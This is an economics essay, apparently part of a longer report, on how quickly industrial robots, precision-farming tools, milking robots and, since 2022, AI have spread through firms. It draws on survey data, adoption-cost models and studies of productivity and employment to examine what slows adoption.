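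Japanese buyers may have adopted robots sooner partly because Japanese makers developed and launched comparable new robots 20 to 30 percent faster than American makers, using about 10 percent fewer resources. Japanese makers spent 23 percent of the cost on tooling and factories, compared with 4 percent for American makers, and 10 percent on preparing to market the robot, compared with 37 percent. In *Robots and the Imitation Process* (1990), Mansfield applied his 1961 model to robots in both countries, though a good fit would not prove that robots spread by contagion.

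### Two percent of firms, 16 percent of workers

In 2019 the US Census Bureau asked more than 300,000 firms about their use of robots between 2016 and 2018. *Automation and the Workforce* (Acemoglu, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) found that only 2 percent of firms used robots, but those firms employed 15.7 percent of workers. In manufacturing, 8.7 percent of firms used robots, and they employed 45.1 percent of the sector's workers.

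The second pair of figures overstates how much work robots did. Only 15 to 18 percent of firms with robots or AI described their use as high, and about half called it low. A firm with robots at one site may employ thousands of people at sites without any. The U.S. Census Bureau's *2018 Data Measures Automation in U.S. Businesses* (2020) gives preliminary figures by plant. On that stricter measure, more than 30 percent of workers in transport equipment, primary metals, and plastics and rubber still worked in plants with robots.

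The Bureau also asked what had limited firms' use of robots. Firms could choose more than one answer.

| Limiting factor | Firms without robots | Firms with robots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not applicable to this business | 50% | 8% |
| Too expensive | 7% | 17% |
| Lacked access to capital | 1% | 7% |
| Lacked skilled people | 1% | 4% |
| Technology not mature | 1% | 4% |
| No limiting factor | 41% | 64% |

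Differing returns are the most obvious explanation for the first row. A law firm has no use for a robot that welds car bodies, and shoe stitching is still hard to automate. Hardly any firms without robots cited a lack of capital, but a firm that has never looked into robots doesn't know what they cost or whether it could borrow the money, and it might well tick "not applicable". The 41 percent that had no robots and saw no obstacle are harder to interpret, because many may never have considered buying one.

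Larger firms were more likely to use robots within industries too. Of firms in the top percentile for employment, 5.1 percent used robots, compared with 1.7 percent of those between the 50th and 75th percentiles. Among firms of similar size, younger ones were generally more likely to use them. Acemoglu and colleagues attribute the size pattern to the fixed cost of fitting a robot into production, which can reach four times the price of the equipment. About 90 percent of firms with robots also used specialised software, compared with 40 percent of all firms.

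### Working out the cost of adoption in Denmark

The cost of rearranging a factory around a robot is harder to find than the robot's price. In *Robot Adoption and Labor Market Dynamics*, Humlum (2021) estimated the total cost from the behaviour of Danish manufacturers. Denmark imports nearly all its robots, so customs records show which firms bought them and when. About 70 percent of the buyers made all their purchases in a single year, and the average buyer spent about $600,000 on the machines.

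In Humlum's model, a firm compares the cost of adopting with the profits it expects to gain. Larger firms gain more because they can spread the improvement over more output. Let G be the gain from having robots, compared with staying without them and keeping the option to adopt later. The cost has a part c that is the same for all firms and a part that varies randomly, with ν measuring how widely it varies. The yearly chance P that a firm adopts satisfies

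ln[P/(1 − P)] = (G − c)/ν

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the common cost c is $6 million and ν is $1 million. A firm that would gain $3 million has a 4.7 percent chance of adopting in a given year, and one that would gain $2 million has a 1.8 percent chance. If only 1.8 percent of the first group adopted, c would be $7 million. Researchers can therefore infer c from the speed of diffusion once they know the gains, and they can infer ν from the difference in size between adopters and other firms. Danish adopters were 2.61 times as large as non-adopters in 2018. The ratio would have been about six if all firms had faced the same cost, and about 1.2 if size had not affected the decision.

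By 2018, 31 percent of Danish manufacturers had adopted robots, which had been available to them for almost 30 years. To explain why so many had not, the model has to include an adoption cost, common to all firms, equal to a year's sales at an adopting firm. The firms that adopted robots had unusually low costs. Their average cost fell from 117 percent of sales in 1990 to 10 percent in 2018.

Humlum checked these estimates against actual spending. By an industry rule of thumb, machines make up a third of the cost of a working robot system, so $600,000 of machines implies a total of about $1.8 million, or 13 percent of an adopter's yearly sales. The model's estimate for 2015 is higher, at 25 percent. The common cost also fell more slowly than the price of robots. Humlum concludes that costs other than machinery slowed the spread of robots, which fits the idea that complementary investment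 was the obstacle.

That conclusion depends on what else the estimated cost includes. The model assumes that robots raise productivity by the same percentage in every manufacturing firm. It treats a firm as facing a high cost if robots would be useless for its products, or if its owner doesn't know about them, can't get a loan or expects trouble from the workforce. The data identify the effect of firm size well. They also show that something besides the price of the machine mattered, but not how much of it was reorganisation, ignorance or poor fit. The American survey suggests that poor fit was a large part of it.

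### What changes after a firm buys robots

Humlum matched 454 robot adopters with firms in the same industry that had similar sales and paid a similar share of wages to line workers in the three years before adoption. Four years after adoption, their sales were about 20 percent higher than they would otherwise have been, and their total wage bill was 8 percent higher. Spending on production workers fell by about 20 percent, while spending on engineers, technicians and researchers rose by about 30 percent.

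The changes built up over several years, probably because firms were still making complementary investments after the robots arrived. Rodrigo (2021) explains a similar delay with a model in which part of a firm's organisational know-how is useless with the new technology and has to be rebuilt.

These estimates could be too high if some firms bought robots because they had just won a large order, since their sales would have risen anyway. Acemoglu et al. (2025) note that adopters are often already on a different path from other firms. They also list studies from France, Spain, Canada and the United States in which adopters grew faster and hired more people. Some of that growth comes at the expense of competitors without robots, so an industry as a whole may gain less than its adopters do.

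A count of adopters can understate a technology's effect on the economy. In Humlum's model, Danish consumers had received more than half of the eventual price reductions from robots when only about 30 percent of manufacturers had adopted them, because the firms with the most to gain adopted first.

### Five million robots

According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, factories installed just over 600,000 robots in 2025, 11 percent more than the year before. The number in use rose by 9 percent to 5 million, more than double the number seven years earlier. That total grew by about 400,000, so roughly a third of the new robots made up for old ones going out of use.

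Nearly all the growth in installations came from China, which installed 354,000 robots, almost 60,000 more than its previous record. Elsewhere, installations rose by 12 percent in the United States, to about 38,500, but fell by 19 percent in Japan and 8 percent in Germany.

Factories worldwide now have 152 robots per 10,000 employees, according to the International Federation of Robotics (2026). South Korea has 1,066 and Germany 469, so the average country could install many more before reaching a level that others already find worthwhile. Growth can also speed up after many years. In the Netherlands, the number of robots per 10,000 industrial workers grew about 9 percent a year from 1993 to 2014, from 12 to 68, and then about 21 percent a year to reach 209 in 2020 (Acemoglu et al.).

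### Automatic steering and variable-rate application

Two farm technologies that rely on the same satellite signals have spread at different speeds. Automatic steering keeps a tractor on a precise line across the field. Variable-rate application adjusts the amount of seed or fertiliser for each part of a field, usually following a map of the soil or of past yields.

In US Department of Agriculture surveys, farmers used automatic steering on about 5 percent of corn acreage in 2001 and about 58 percent in 2016. A logistic curve through those points takes about 20 years to rise from 10 to 90 percent. The tractor took at least 35 years to make the same rise, measured by the share of farms using it, but many older machines spread at least as fast as automatic steering. By the late 2010s, farmers also used automatic steering on more than half of soybean and cotton acreage. Variable-rate equipment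 had been on sale since the 1990s, but in 2016 farmers used it on only a little over a third of corn acreage, and on a smaller share of the acreage of most other crops.

Automatic steering requires few other changes. A farmer can add it to an existing tractor, and the driver does not have to interpret any data. Suppose a driver pulling a 40-foot planter overlaps each pass by 2 feet, and automatic steering cuts the overlap to 6 inches. The farmer then makes about 4 percent fewer passes and saves that much time and fuel, starting on the first day.

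Variable-rate application requires a good map, a rule for turning it into fertiliser rates, and equipment that can apply those rates. The gain may still be small, because a crop near its best fertiliser rate loses little from a modest error. Suppose each acre loses $0.004 times the square of the error in pounds. If half a field needs 120 pounds an acre and the other half 180, spreading 150 everywhere loses $3.60 an acre. A farmer who paid $5 an acre for mapping and variable-rate spreading to avoid that loss would be $1.40 an acre worse off. If the two halves needed 90 and 210 pounds, the loss would be $14.40 an acre, and the same service would leave the farmer $9.40 an acre better off. The return therefore depends on how much the soil varies, and a farmer may need several harvests to learn whether the rule works.

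David Schimmelpfennig, an economist at the Department, estimated from a 2010 survey that yield and soil mapping raised corn farms' operating profit by almost 3 percent, automatic steering by about 2.5 percent, and variable-rate application by about 1.1 percent. Yet mapping spread more slowly than steering. Higher returns can explain why steering spread faster than variable-rate application, but not why it spread faster than mapping. A plausible reason is that farmers had to put effort into learning to use the mapping data, though the surveys do not measure that effort directly.

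Larger farms adopted first, as expected if adoption is profitable only above a threshold size. In 2023, about 70 percent of large crop farms in the United States used automatic steering, compared with about 52 percent of midsize ones.

### Milking robots

A milking robot is a stall that a cow enters when she chooses. Sensors find her teats and an arm attaches the cups. Dutch farmers began using milking robots commercially in 1992. One stall serves about 60 cows and typically costs between $150,000 and $250,000, not including any work on the barn.

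Farmers can't buy part of a milking robot, so the cost per cow depends on how fully the herd uses each one. If a robot costs $36,000 a year to own and run, the cost per cow is $600 with 60 cows and $900 with 40. If a farmer with 72 cows buys a second robot, the two cost $1,000 per cow. Very large herds save little more per cow because they need proportionally more robots, whereas a conventional milking parlour gets cheaper per cow as the herd grows. Milking robots have therefore appealed especially to family farms with one hundred to a few hundred cows, and less to large dairies with hired milkers.

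Milking robots also change the farmer's routine. The farmer no longer milks at fixed hours, but has to respond to alarms at night and fetch cows that don't come to the machine. Feed in the stall draws the cows in, and gates may direct them around the barn. Some cows never suit the machine and have to leave the herd. Switching also means abandoning the investment in a working parlour, so the best time to switch is often when the old parlour needs replacing. All these factors slow adoption, so adoption figures alone don't show how much each one matters.

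### Robots guided by modern AI

Older factory robots mostly repeat fixed movements. Modern AI could let robots recognise unfamiliar objects and work out how to handle them, so they could do more kinds of jobs. Humanoid robots are the most publicised examples. According to a Federation release carried in LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), worldwide sales of full-size humanoids reached about 7,000 in 2025, a little over 1 percent of the number of industrial robots that factories installed.

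Those sales were for commercial and professional use, not research or entertainment, but a sale does not show that the robot is profitable to use. The Federation calls the pilot projects impressive but says most humanoids in use do specialised jobs and often need a remote operator. A company that pays a remote operator saves little labour. The Federation also points to unsettled safety rules, the expense of training and upkeep, and a weak financial case for using humanoids, especially in factories. Firms that hold back for these reasons are waiting for a better machine, as corn farmers waited for the Farmall.

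Many more of the less versatile robots are in paid use. Sales of professional service robots, which work mostly outside manufacturing, rose by 24 percent to almost 250,000 in 2025. About 117,500 of them moved goods in places such as warehouses. Customers in the United States now usually pay for such robots as a service, which spares them the purchase price. The sales figures do not separate robots that rely on modern AI from those that follow simpler programs, so they cannot show how much of the growth AI caused.

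The Federation expects AI and easier programming to make industrial robots cheaper to install and useful for more jobs. That would reduce the integration costs that seem to have delayed Danish manufacturers. Even so, it forecasts steady growth, from 655,000 installations in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029. This is about 7 percent a year, slower than the 11 percent growth in 2025.

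## How far AI has spread through firms

AI has reached many workplaces since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. By late 2026, about a quarter of American businesses were using AI, and about half of American employees used it at least occasionally. It has spread this far partly because an office worker can simply open a chatbot in a web browser, while a factory has to buy, install and program a robot before the robot can do any work.

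How far AI appears to have spread depends heavily on whether one counts firms, counts workers, or measures the share of work done with AI or the money spent on it. A rise in one measure is a poor guide to how much another has risen.

### Firms that use AI at all

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau surveys about 200,000 businesses. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in the latest results, 25.0 percent had used AI in the previous two weeks and 28.2 percent expected to be using it within six months. More than 60 percent of computing and publishing businesses were using AI. The current overall share is 2.3 percentage points higher than firms had predicted six months earlier.

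The Bureau has changed its question twice, which makes the long-run trend hard to determine. It first asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that the share answering yes rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent in late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about use in any business function, and the share jumped to 17 or 18 percent. Most of that increase came from firms that already used AI for tasks such as marketing or accounting.

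The second change followed an executive order. Since 19 October 2026, the Bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, wondered whether the new term would affect the answers. The 25 percent figure probably comes from answers to the new wording, but it is only 0.4 points above the previous reading, so the change does not seem to have made much difference.

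Large firms are more likely to use AI. In Willison's averages for the surveys up to early October, 41 percent of businesses with at least 250 employees used it, compared with 24 percent of those with 20 to 49 and 23 percent of those with one to four. A large firm has more people who might try AI, so it would be more likely to report some use even if its employees were no keener than those at smaller firms. The similar figures for very small and medium-sized firms suggest that the threshold size for adopting a chatbot is close to zero.

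Custom-built AI can cost more than the labor it saves. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* gives the example of a bakery with five bakers, each paid $48,000 a year, who spend about 6 percent of their time checking ingredients. A computer-vision system that took over this task would save about $14,000 a year, far less than it would cost. By the model's estimates, only 23 percent of the pay for tasks that computer vision could do went to tasks that were worth automating. The estimates use 2022 wages and assume that each firm pays for its own system. If suppliers served whole industries, the share could reach 88 percent.

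Other surveys give much higher rates of use. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the Census figures with a survey by the consultancy McKinsey and with payment records from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software.

| Sample | What counts as use | Share using AI |
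| --- | --- | --- |
| American businesses, late 2026 | Any business function in the last two weeks | 25% |
| American businesses that use Ramp, September 2026 | Paying for an AI product that month | 56% |
| Firms in four countries, early 2026 | The executive says the firm actively uses AI | 69% |
| Organisations in 97 countries, May–June 2026 | Regular use in at least one function | Nearly 90% |

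Much of the difference comes from the samples. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion, while most American businesses have only a few employees. Ramp's customers have chosen a fairly new financial service, so they may be quicker than most to try AI.

How a survey asks about AI also affects the rate it finds. The European Union's survey lists eight AI technologies, which may remind firms of uses they would otherwise forget. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) used the European figures to estimate that 34 percent of American firms would have reported using AI in early 2025 if the Bureau had asked about all business uses. That is twice the rate the Bureau found when it did ask. The true American rate may therefore be higher than 25 percent, although the European pattern may not hold in the United States.

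### Workers who use it

The polling company Gallup asks American employees how often they use AI at work. The table combines figures from Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* with more recent ones from Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*.

| Use of AI at work | August 2025 | August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least a few times a year | 45% | 53% |
| At least a few times a week | 23% | 32% |
| Daily | 10% | 16% |

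In 2023, when Gallup first asked, 21 percent of workers used AI at least a few times a year. That measure includes a worker who asks a chatbot three questions in a year, so daily use is a better guide to how many people depend on AI. In August 2026, daily use was 44 percent in technology, 29 percent in finance and 24 percent in professional services. In the other seven industries it ranged from 8 to 17 percent.

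The Census Bureau's figures for workers are close to Gallup's. CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* reports that about 55 percent of workers use AI on the job.

Half of workers can use AI when only a quarter of businesses do, because the businesses that use it employ more people. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found that 18 percent of American firms used AI in at least one function between November 2025 and January 2026. When they weighted firms by number of employees, the figure was 32 percent. Some employees also use AI without their firm formally adopting it.

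### How much of the work involves AI

Bonney and colleagues found that 57 percent of firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions, most often in sales and marketing, strategy, and IT. Two-thirds of these firms used it only to help people with their tasks. Employees who used AI mainly used it to write, analyse documents and look for information.

Executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, or about 4 percent of a 40-hour week. A programmer, though, may use it for most of the day. Frequent users told Gallup that they now spend less time searching and writing, but most saw no change in how much they collaborate or how much mental effort their work takes (Kemp 2026, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*).

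These surveys poorly measure the newest kind of use, in which an AI agent works on a task for hours with little supervision. A firm whose agents write most of its software and a firm whose receptionist drafts emails with a chatbot each count as one user. According to Business Data Solutions' *Enterprise AI Adoption*, which credits the AI Index 2026, the share of organisations using agents was still below 10 percent in nearly every business function. That share may have risen since, because the best agents of late 2026 are much more capable than those of a year earlier.

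### Money spent on AI

Spending on AI has grown much faster than the number of users. Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) that Anthropic, a leading AI developer, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Revenue grew by about 144 percent in the second quarter and about 47 percent in the third. If it continued to grow at the slower rate, it would still increase nearly fivefold in a year.

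While Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold, the share of American employees who used AI daily grew from 10 to 16 percent. Some of the extra revenue came from outside the United States, and some may have been taken from other developers. Existing customers probably also bought far more, since an agent that works through a large program uses much more computing than a chatbot that answers a question, and counts of users don't measure that increase.

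Revenue has the opposite fault, because it measures what customers paid rather than what they gained. It is also still small relative to the economy. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic's sales would total $68 billion a year, about 0.2 percent of American GDP even if every customer were American.

Investment in data centres and chips is a poor measure of adoption, because companies build them for customers they hope to have later. Lichtenberg reports that American investment in AI hardware is $697 billion a year above its 2022 level, an increase equal to 2.1 percent of GDP. The increase is about ten times Anthropic's annual rate of sales.

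### Computers and the internet at the same age

People have taken up generative AI faster than they took up personal computers or the internet. Business Data Solutions, again citing the AI Index, reports that 53 percent of the population was using it within three years. This comparison counts all users, including students and people at home.

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, compares the spread of generative AI, the personal computer and the internet, counting from each one's first mass-market product. Total use of generative AI had grown faster than use of either earlier technology, but its use at work had grown only about as fast as that of the personal computer.

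Both comparisons favour AI in one respect, because chatbots run on computers, phones and networks that people already have, and many are free to try. In the early 1980s, a firm had to buy each worker a computer that cost thousands of dollars. AI's fast start is partly a result of what firms had already spent on computers and the internet.

The starting date also matters. Some firms were using other kinds of AI well before ChatGPT, though Brookings cites an estimate that fewer than 6 percent of American firms did. Counting from ChatGPT's launch leaves out those years, just as counting from the first popular personal computer leaves out the decades when large companies used mainframes.

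Productivity comparisons give a much longer timescale. Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn’t Technology Sped Up Productivity?* reports that steam power took nearly 50 years to show up in American productivity statistics. For the electric motor and the internal combustion engine, the period of slow productivity growth lasted about 25 years. ChatGPT came out only four years ago, so AI's absence from the statistics would not yet make it slower than these technologies.

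### Danish office workers

The best evidence on how chatbots affected their early users comes from Denmark. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations that AI could affect, including software development, marketing, teaching and IT support. They linked the answers to government records of each worker's pay and hours up to December 2024.

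Workers who used chatbots earned more than those who did not, but they had already earned more before ChatGPT existed. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore compared how much users' earnings had grown since ChatGPT's launch with the growth for similar non-users in the same occupation, and made a corresponding comparison between workplaces. They found no effect on earnings or hours, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than 2 percent. They also found no effect among daily users or among workers who saved more than an hour on each day they used a chatbot.

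According to a summary of *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, 43 percent of workers had employers who encouraged chatbot use, and only 6 percent had employers who banned it. Among workers whose employers took no position, 41 percent used chatbots, compared with 93 percent where employers encouraged use and also provided company chatbots and training. Some workers took on new tasks, such as checking AI's output or setting up chatbots for colleagues, and 85 percent of users spent at least some of the time they saved on other parts of their job.

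Users were also somewhat more likely to change occupation, often to IT support or clerical work. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for those who switched than for other Danish workers, but too few switched to affect the average.

The study is strong evidence that the chatbots of 2023 and 2024 did not quickly change their users' pay or hours. The chatbots may still have produced value, because a firm can get more work done without paying its staff more. The study's records end in 2024, so they can't show the effects of agents that can finish a day's programming by themselves.

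### AI in American factories

*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that early users of AI in manufacturing became less productive at first. It used Census surveys for 2017 and 2021 and records of tens of thousands of businesses up to 2022. It covered AI that makes predictions or decisions in production, such as cameras that spot faulty goods, most of which predated modern chatbots. Another paper by the same team, *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (2026), found that 22.8 percent of plants used any AI in 2021. The reasons plants most often gave for holding back were cost and the lack of a suitable use.

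McElheran and colleagues built an index of how much AI each plant used. A plant one standard deviation higher on the index had total factor productivity 1.33 percent lower than otherwise similar plants. This comparison could be misleading if, for example, struggling plants turned to AI for help, so the researchers also looked at differences in AI use that they could trace to whether a plant had people with AI skills. The loss was then about 44 percent.

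A loss that large would ruin most factories, and McElheran and colleagues don't regard it as typical. The estimate applies to plants whose decision to use AI depended on having the right skills, and excludes firms so well prepared that they would have adopted it anyway. It also assumes that AI skills affect productivity only through the use of AI. Both the smaller and larger estimates indicate that early users lost productivity, but the size of the loss is very uncertain.

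Plants that used AI held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut jobs, which suggests they were changing how they worked. The productivity losses were mostly at older plants, where about half of the loss came from dropping management practices that had worked well, such as systematic monitoring of production. The pattern looks like a J-curve, but the dip was largely a real loss of productivity and not just the effect of uncounted investment.

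Early users that survived did better later. Between 2017 and 2021, younger plants that used one standard deviation more AI had about 2 percent higher growth in labour productivity. Firms that used more AI also added 0.8 percent more jobs, while manufacturing employment fell by 1.5 percent. These gains are less certain than they look, because the figures exclude plants that closed and the researchers did not know the exact year in which each plant adopted AI.

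### Output and hiring in 2026

Nine in ten executives told Yotzov and colleagues that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the past three years. On average, executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and reduce employment by 0.7 percent over the next three years. Employees expected AI to increase employment by 0.5 percent. The forecasts show what executives were planning for in early 2026, but executives were no better able than anyone else to know how good AI would become.

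Tabarrok reports that in the Census Bureau's survey for November 2025 to February 2026, 2.3 percent of firms said AI had increased their employment in the previous six months and 2.0 percent said AI had reduced it. If those are shares of all firms, nearly a quarter of firms using AI reported a change in employment because of it.

Bonney and colleagues found that firms that used AI more widely tended to perform better commercially and were more likely to have cut jobs because of AI. This correlation doesn't establish that AI caused the better performance, because successful firms can afford more AI.

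Announced layoffs are a less reliable measure. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that American companies had blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. The monthly number varies widely; by another firm's count, employers blamed AI for 38,579 job cuts in May 2026 and 1,265 in October. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, and one that quietly stops hiring does not appear in the count.

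Young workers may be losing ground in this second way. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) estimated that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19 percent below its expected level (reported in Faisal, 2026, *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*). Employment was flat or rising in jobs where people mostly use AI to support their own work. The Stanford researchers warn that their figures don't establish how much of the gap AI caused. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar fall in early-career jobs in Denmark, but firms that adopted chatbots were not responsible for it.

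### Why national productivity cannot settle the matter

Output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the previous two years, so productivity growth did not visibly speed up as more people used AI. But the national figure doesn't show whether growth would have been even lower without AI.

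AI's contribution to productivity growth so far is also probably small compared with the usual variation in that growth. If the 32 percent of employees who use AI at least a few times a week each saved one hour in a 40-hour week and spent it on equally useful work, output per hour would be about 0.8 percent higher than without AI. Spread over three years, that gain would have added less than 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth. A change in the mix of industries, a cautious year for hiring or a later revision of the data could easily hide it.

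The investment boom makes the figures even harder to interpret. Goldman Sachs estimates that construction employment linked to data centres has grown by 319,000 jobs more than the general trend since 2022. Building a data centre adds to national output and hours worked, whether or not customers use the computers productively. A J-curve could also be obscuring some of AI's early benefit.

### First use and reorganisation

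Firms have started using AI faster than they adopted most earlier technologies. The share of firms using AI in the Census Bureau's data rose from 18 percent around the start of 2026 to 25 percent late that year. On a logistic curve, adoption at that pace would take about ten years to rise from 10 to 90 percent, assuming that nearly all businesses eventually use AI. Answers to the Bureau's original, narrower question imply about nine years, and the growth of daily use among employees implies about eight. The average for the 21 older innovations was 15 years. The AI estimates are each based on a single year of growth, which is weak evidence.

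Reorganisation has been slower and is harder to measure. In August 2026, 49 percent of employees told Gallup that their organisation had integrated AI, up from 41 percent in February, but only 26 percent said it had communicated a clear plan for doing so. In organisations with AI, 65 percent of employees said in May that it had improved their productivity, while 14 percent strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 37 percent of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, no more than in its previous survey.

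## Which causes of delay apply to highly capable AI

Most companies report that AI has not yet affected their profits. They may have been slow to use its capabilities, or it may still be unable to do enough of their work.

### Is an AI worker easier to take on than a person?

In *Thoughts on AI progress*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argued that AI companies earn far less than the tens of trillions of dollars knowledge workers earn each year because their models cannot yet do the work. He dismissed slow diffusion as "cope", slang for a comforting excuse. Companies hire people all the time, even though hiring is slow and a bad choice is expensive, and Patel argued that an AI as good as a person would be easier to take on. It could read a company's files in minutes and use what other copies had learned, and an employer who was happy with one copy could start another. Patel also cited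 the AI researcher Steven Byrnes's point that skilled immigrants fit into a new economy straight away.

In Patel's February 2026 interview *We are near the end of the exponential*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he expected AI to spread faster than any earlier technology, "but not infinitely fast". His example was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A programmer working alone can install it and start at once, but a large company takes many months longer. Its lawyers and security staff have to approve the product, its executives have to understand why they should spend perhaps $50 million on it, and its managers have to introduce it to perhaps 3,000 programmers. Amodei thought that once AI amounted to "a country of geniuses in a data center", trillions of dollars in revenue would follow within a year or two, or five at most.

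Amodei was talking about his own product and explaining why Anthropic had ordered less computing power than some competitors. He and Patel disagreed less than it seems, because Patel accepted that diffusion would cause a slight delay and Amodei did not think AI had reached human level.

Patel's comparison with hiring leaves out how much firms have already invested in employing people. Firms have contracts, payrolls, managers and a body of employment law for human workers, but they still have to work out the equivalents for AI. Immigrants are also an imperfect example, since a foreign doctor may wait years for a licence to practise.

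Anthropic's revenue growth in 2026 gives Patel's explanation some support. He put the world's wages at more than $50 trillion a year, about 5,000 times Anthropic's annualized revenue at the start of 2026. By the third quarter, the ratio had fallen to about 740. Models improved a great deal in those months, as his explanation requires, but customers were also getting used to them, which could account for some of the growth.

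Patel now expects AI to match or beat the best human experts in every field by 2030, a milestone he had earlier thought was most of a decade away (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel 2026). He has not changed his mind about today's models. He points out that GPT-6 can solve some of the most famous problems in mathematics but "can't be my video editor" (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel 2026).

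### The case for decades

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expected AI's economic effects to take decades. They separate four stages: researchers invent a method, developers turn it into products, people start using the products, and organisations and laws change to suit them. Each stage can only go so fast, so faster invention may do little to speed up changes in organisations and laws.

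Their evidence is strongest where mistakes can do serious harm. They looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. Hospitals had good reason to be cautious about newer methods. One tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One sign it used was that a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

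The essay's claims about software have held up less well. In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI's effect on real software engineering appeared modest, but it is no longer modest. Their historical comparisons also involve machines that could not help with their own installation, such as electric motors, which could not redesign the factories that adopted them.

They have since qualified their forecast. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they concede that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defends the thesis "unless and until" there is a break of that kind. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still regard human and organisational change as the main limit, but they put more weight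 on reform. For example, if clinical trials delay new drugs, governments could look for faster ways to test them.

If Patel is right, firms will spend heavily within months of being able to buy an AI that can do a whole job, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor's view implies that many industries will leave such an AI largely unused for years. No one can test these predictions yet for most jobs, so the best available evidence is about the individual causes of delay.

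### Fixed costs for small jobs

A general model greatly reduces the fixed cost of automating a small task. Svanberg and colleagues calculated that the bakery would lose money by automating its ingredient checks, but they assumed, reasonably at the time, that engineers would adapt a vision system to that one task. Today the bakery could send photographs to a general model with a written instruction. At 500 photographs a day, 300 days a year and a hypothetical price of one cent each, this would cost $1,500 a year and save about $14,000 worth of the bakers' time. That time is less than a third of one job, spread over five people, so the owner would still have to find a use for it.

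Patel tells a similar story about a biologist who has to judge whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told the biologist that a model could easily learn this. Patel objected that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and no one would pay to train a separate model for every such task. A model that learned from a few corrections, as a new assistant does, would avoid that expense.

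The main costs left are setting the AI up and checking its work. Suppose a task costs $10 by hand and $0.50 by AI, and checking each result costs $5.50. The AI then saves $4 per task. If staff need to check only one result in ten, it saves an average of $8.95. The table shows how many times a firm must do the task before the savings cover the setup cost.

| Cost of setting up | Staff check every result | Staff check one in ten |
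| --- | --- | --- |
| $2,000 | 500 | about 220 |
| $200 | 50 | about 22 |

Easier set-up and greater reliability together cut the threshold by more than 95 percent. Much office work consists of jobs too small to justify custom software, so the lower threshold could make a large amount of it worth automating.

### Waiting for the next model

A farmer who bought a tractor just before a better one came out was stuck with the old one. A firm that pays for AI by use can usually switch to a new model the day it comes out, so it loses little by starting early.

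A firm can lose money it spends adapting to an AI model if a better one soon replaces it. Suppose a firm spends $600,000 on software and procedures that make up for a model's weaknesses, and saves $50,000 a month as a result. If a new model makes all of this unnecessary after nine months, the firm will have saved only $450,000 and would have done better to wait. If the new model takes 18 months, the firm comes out $300,000 ahead. Rapid progress can therefore discourage firms from reorganising around AI even as it encourages people to use it. No study seems to have measured how often this happens.

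### When one task depends on another

AT&T could not automate its switchboards without changing telephones, directories and bills. AI needs fewer such changes if it can use the tools that people already use. It can read an email, fill in a form and operate an old accounting program through the screen. Amodei said scores on OSWorld, a test of how well AI operates a computer, had risen from about 15 percent to between 65 and 70 percent in a little over a year. He thought unreliable computer use was still one of the things holding AI back. In terms of Feigenbaum and Gross's model, using existing tools reduces the penalty for mixing people and machines, so a firm can profit from automating one task at a time.

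A process can't finish before its slowest step. Suppose a purchase takes two days of paperwork and eight days of waiting for three managers to approve it. AI that did the paperwork instantly would cut the total from ten days to eight. To get it down to one day, the company would have to stop requiring three approvals for some purchases. AI could recommend this, but someone with authority would have to agree, and one of the managers might object.

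### Software that AI can rebuild

Old computer systems are a common reason offices don't change how they work. Companies keep these systems because replacing them used to take years and often failed. Two projects in 2026 suggest that this obstacle is shrinking quickly.

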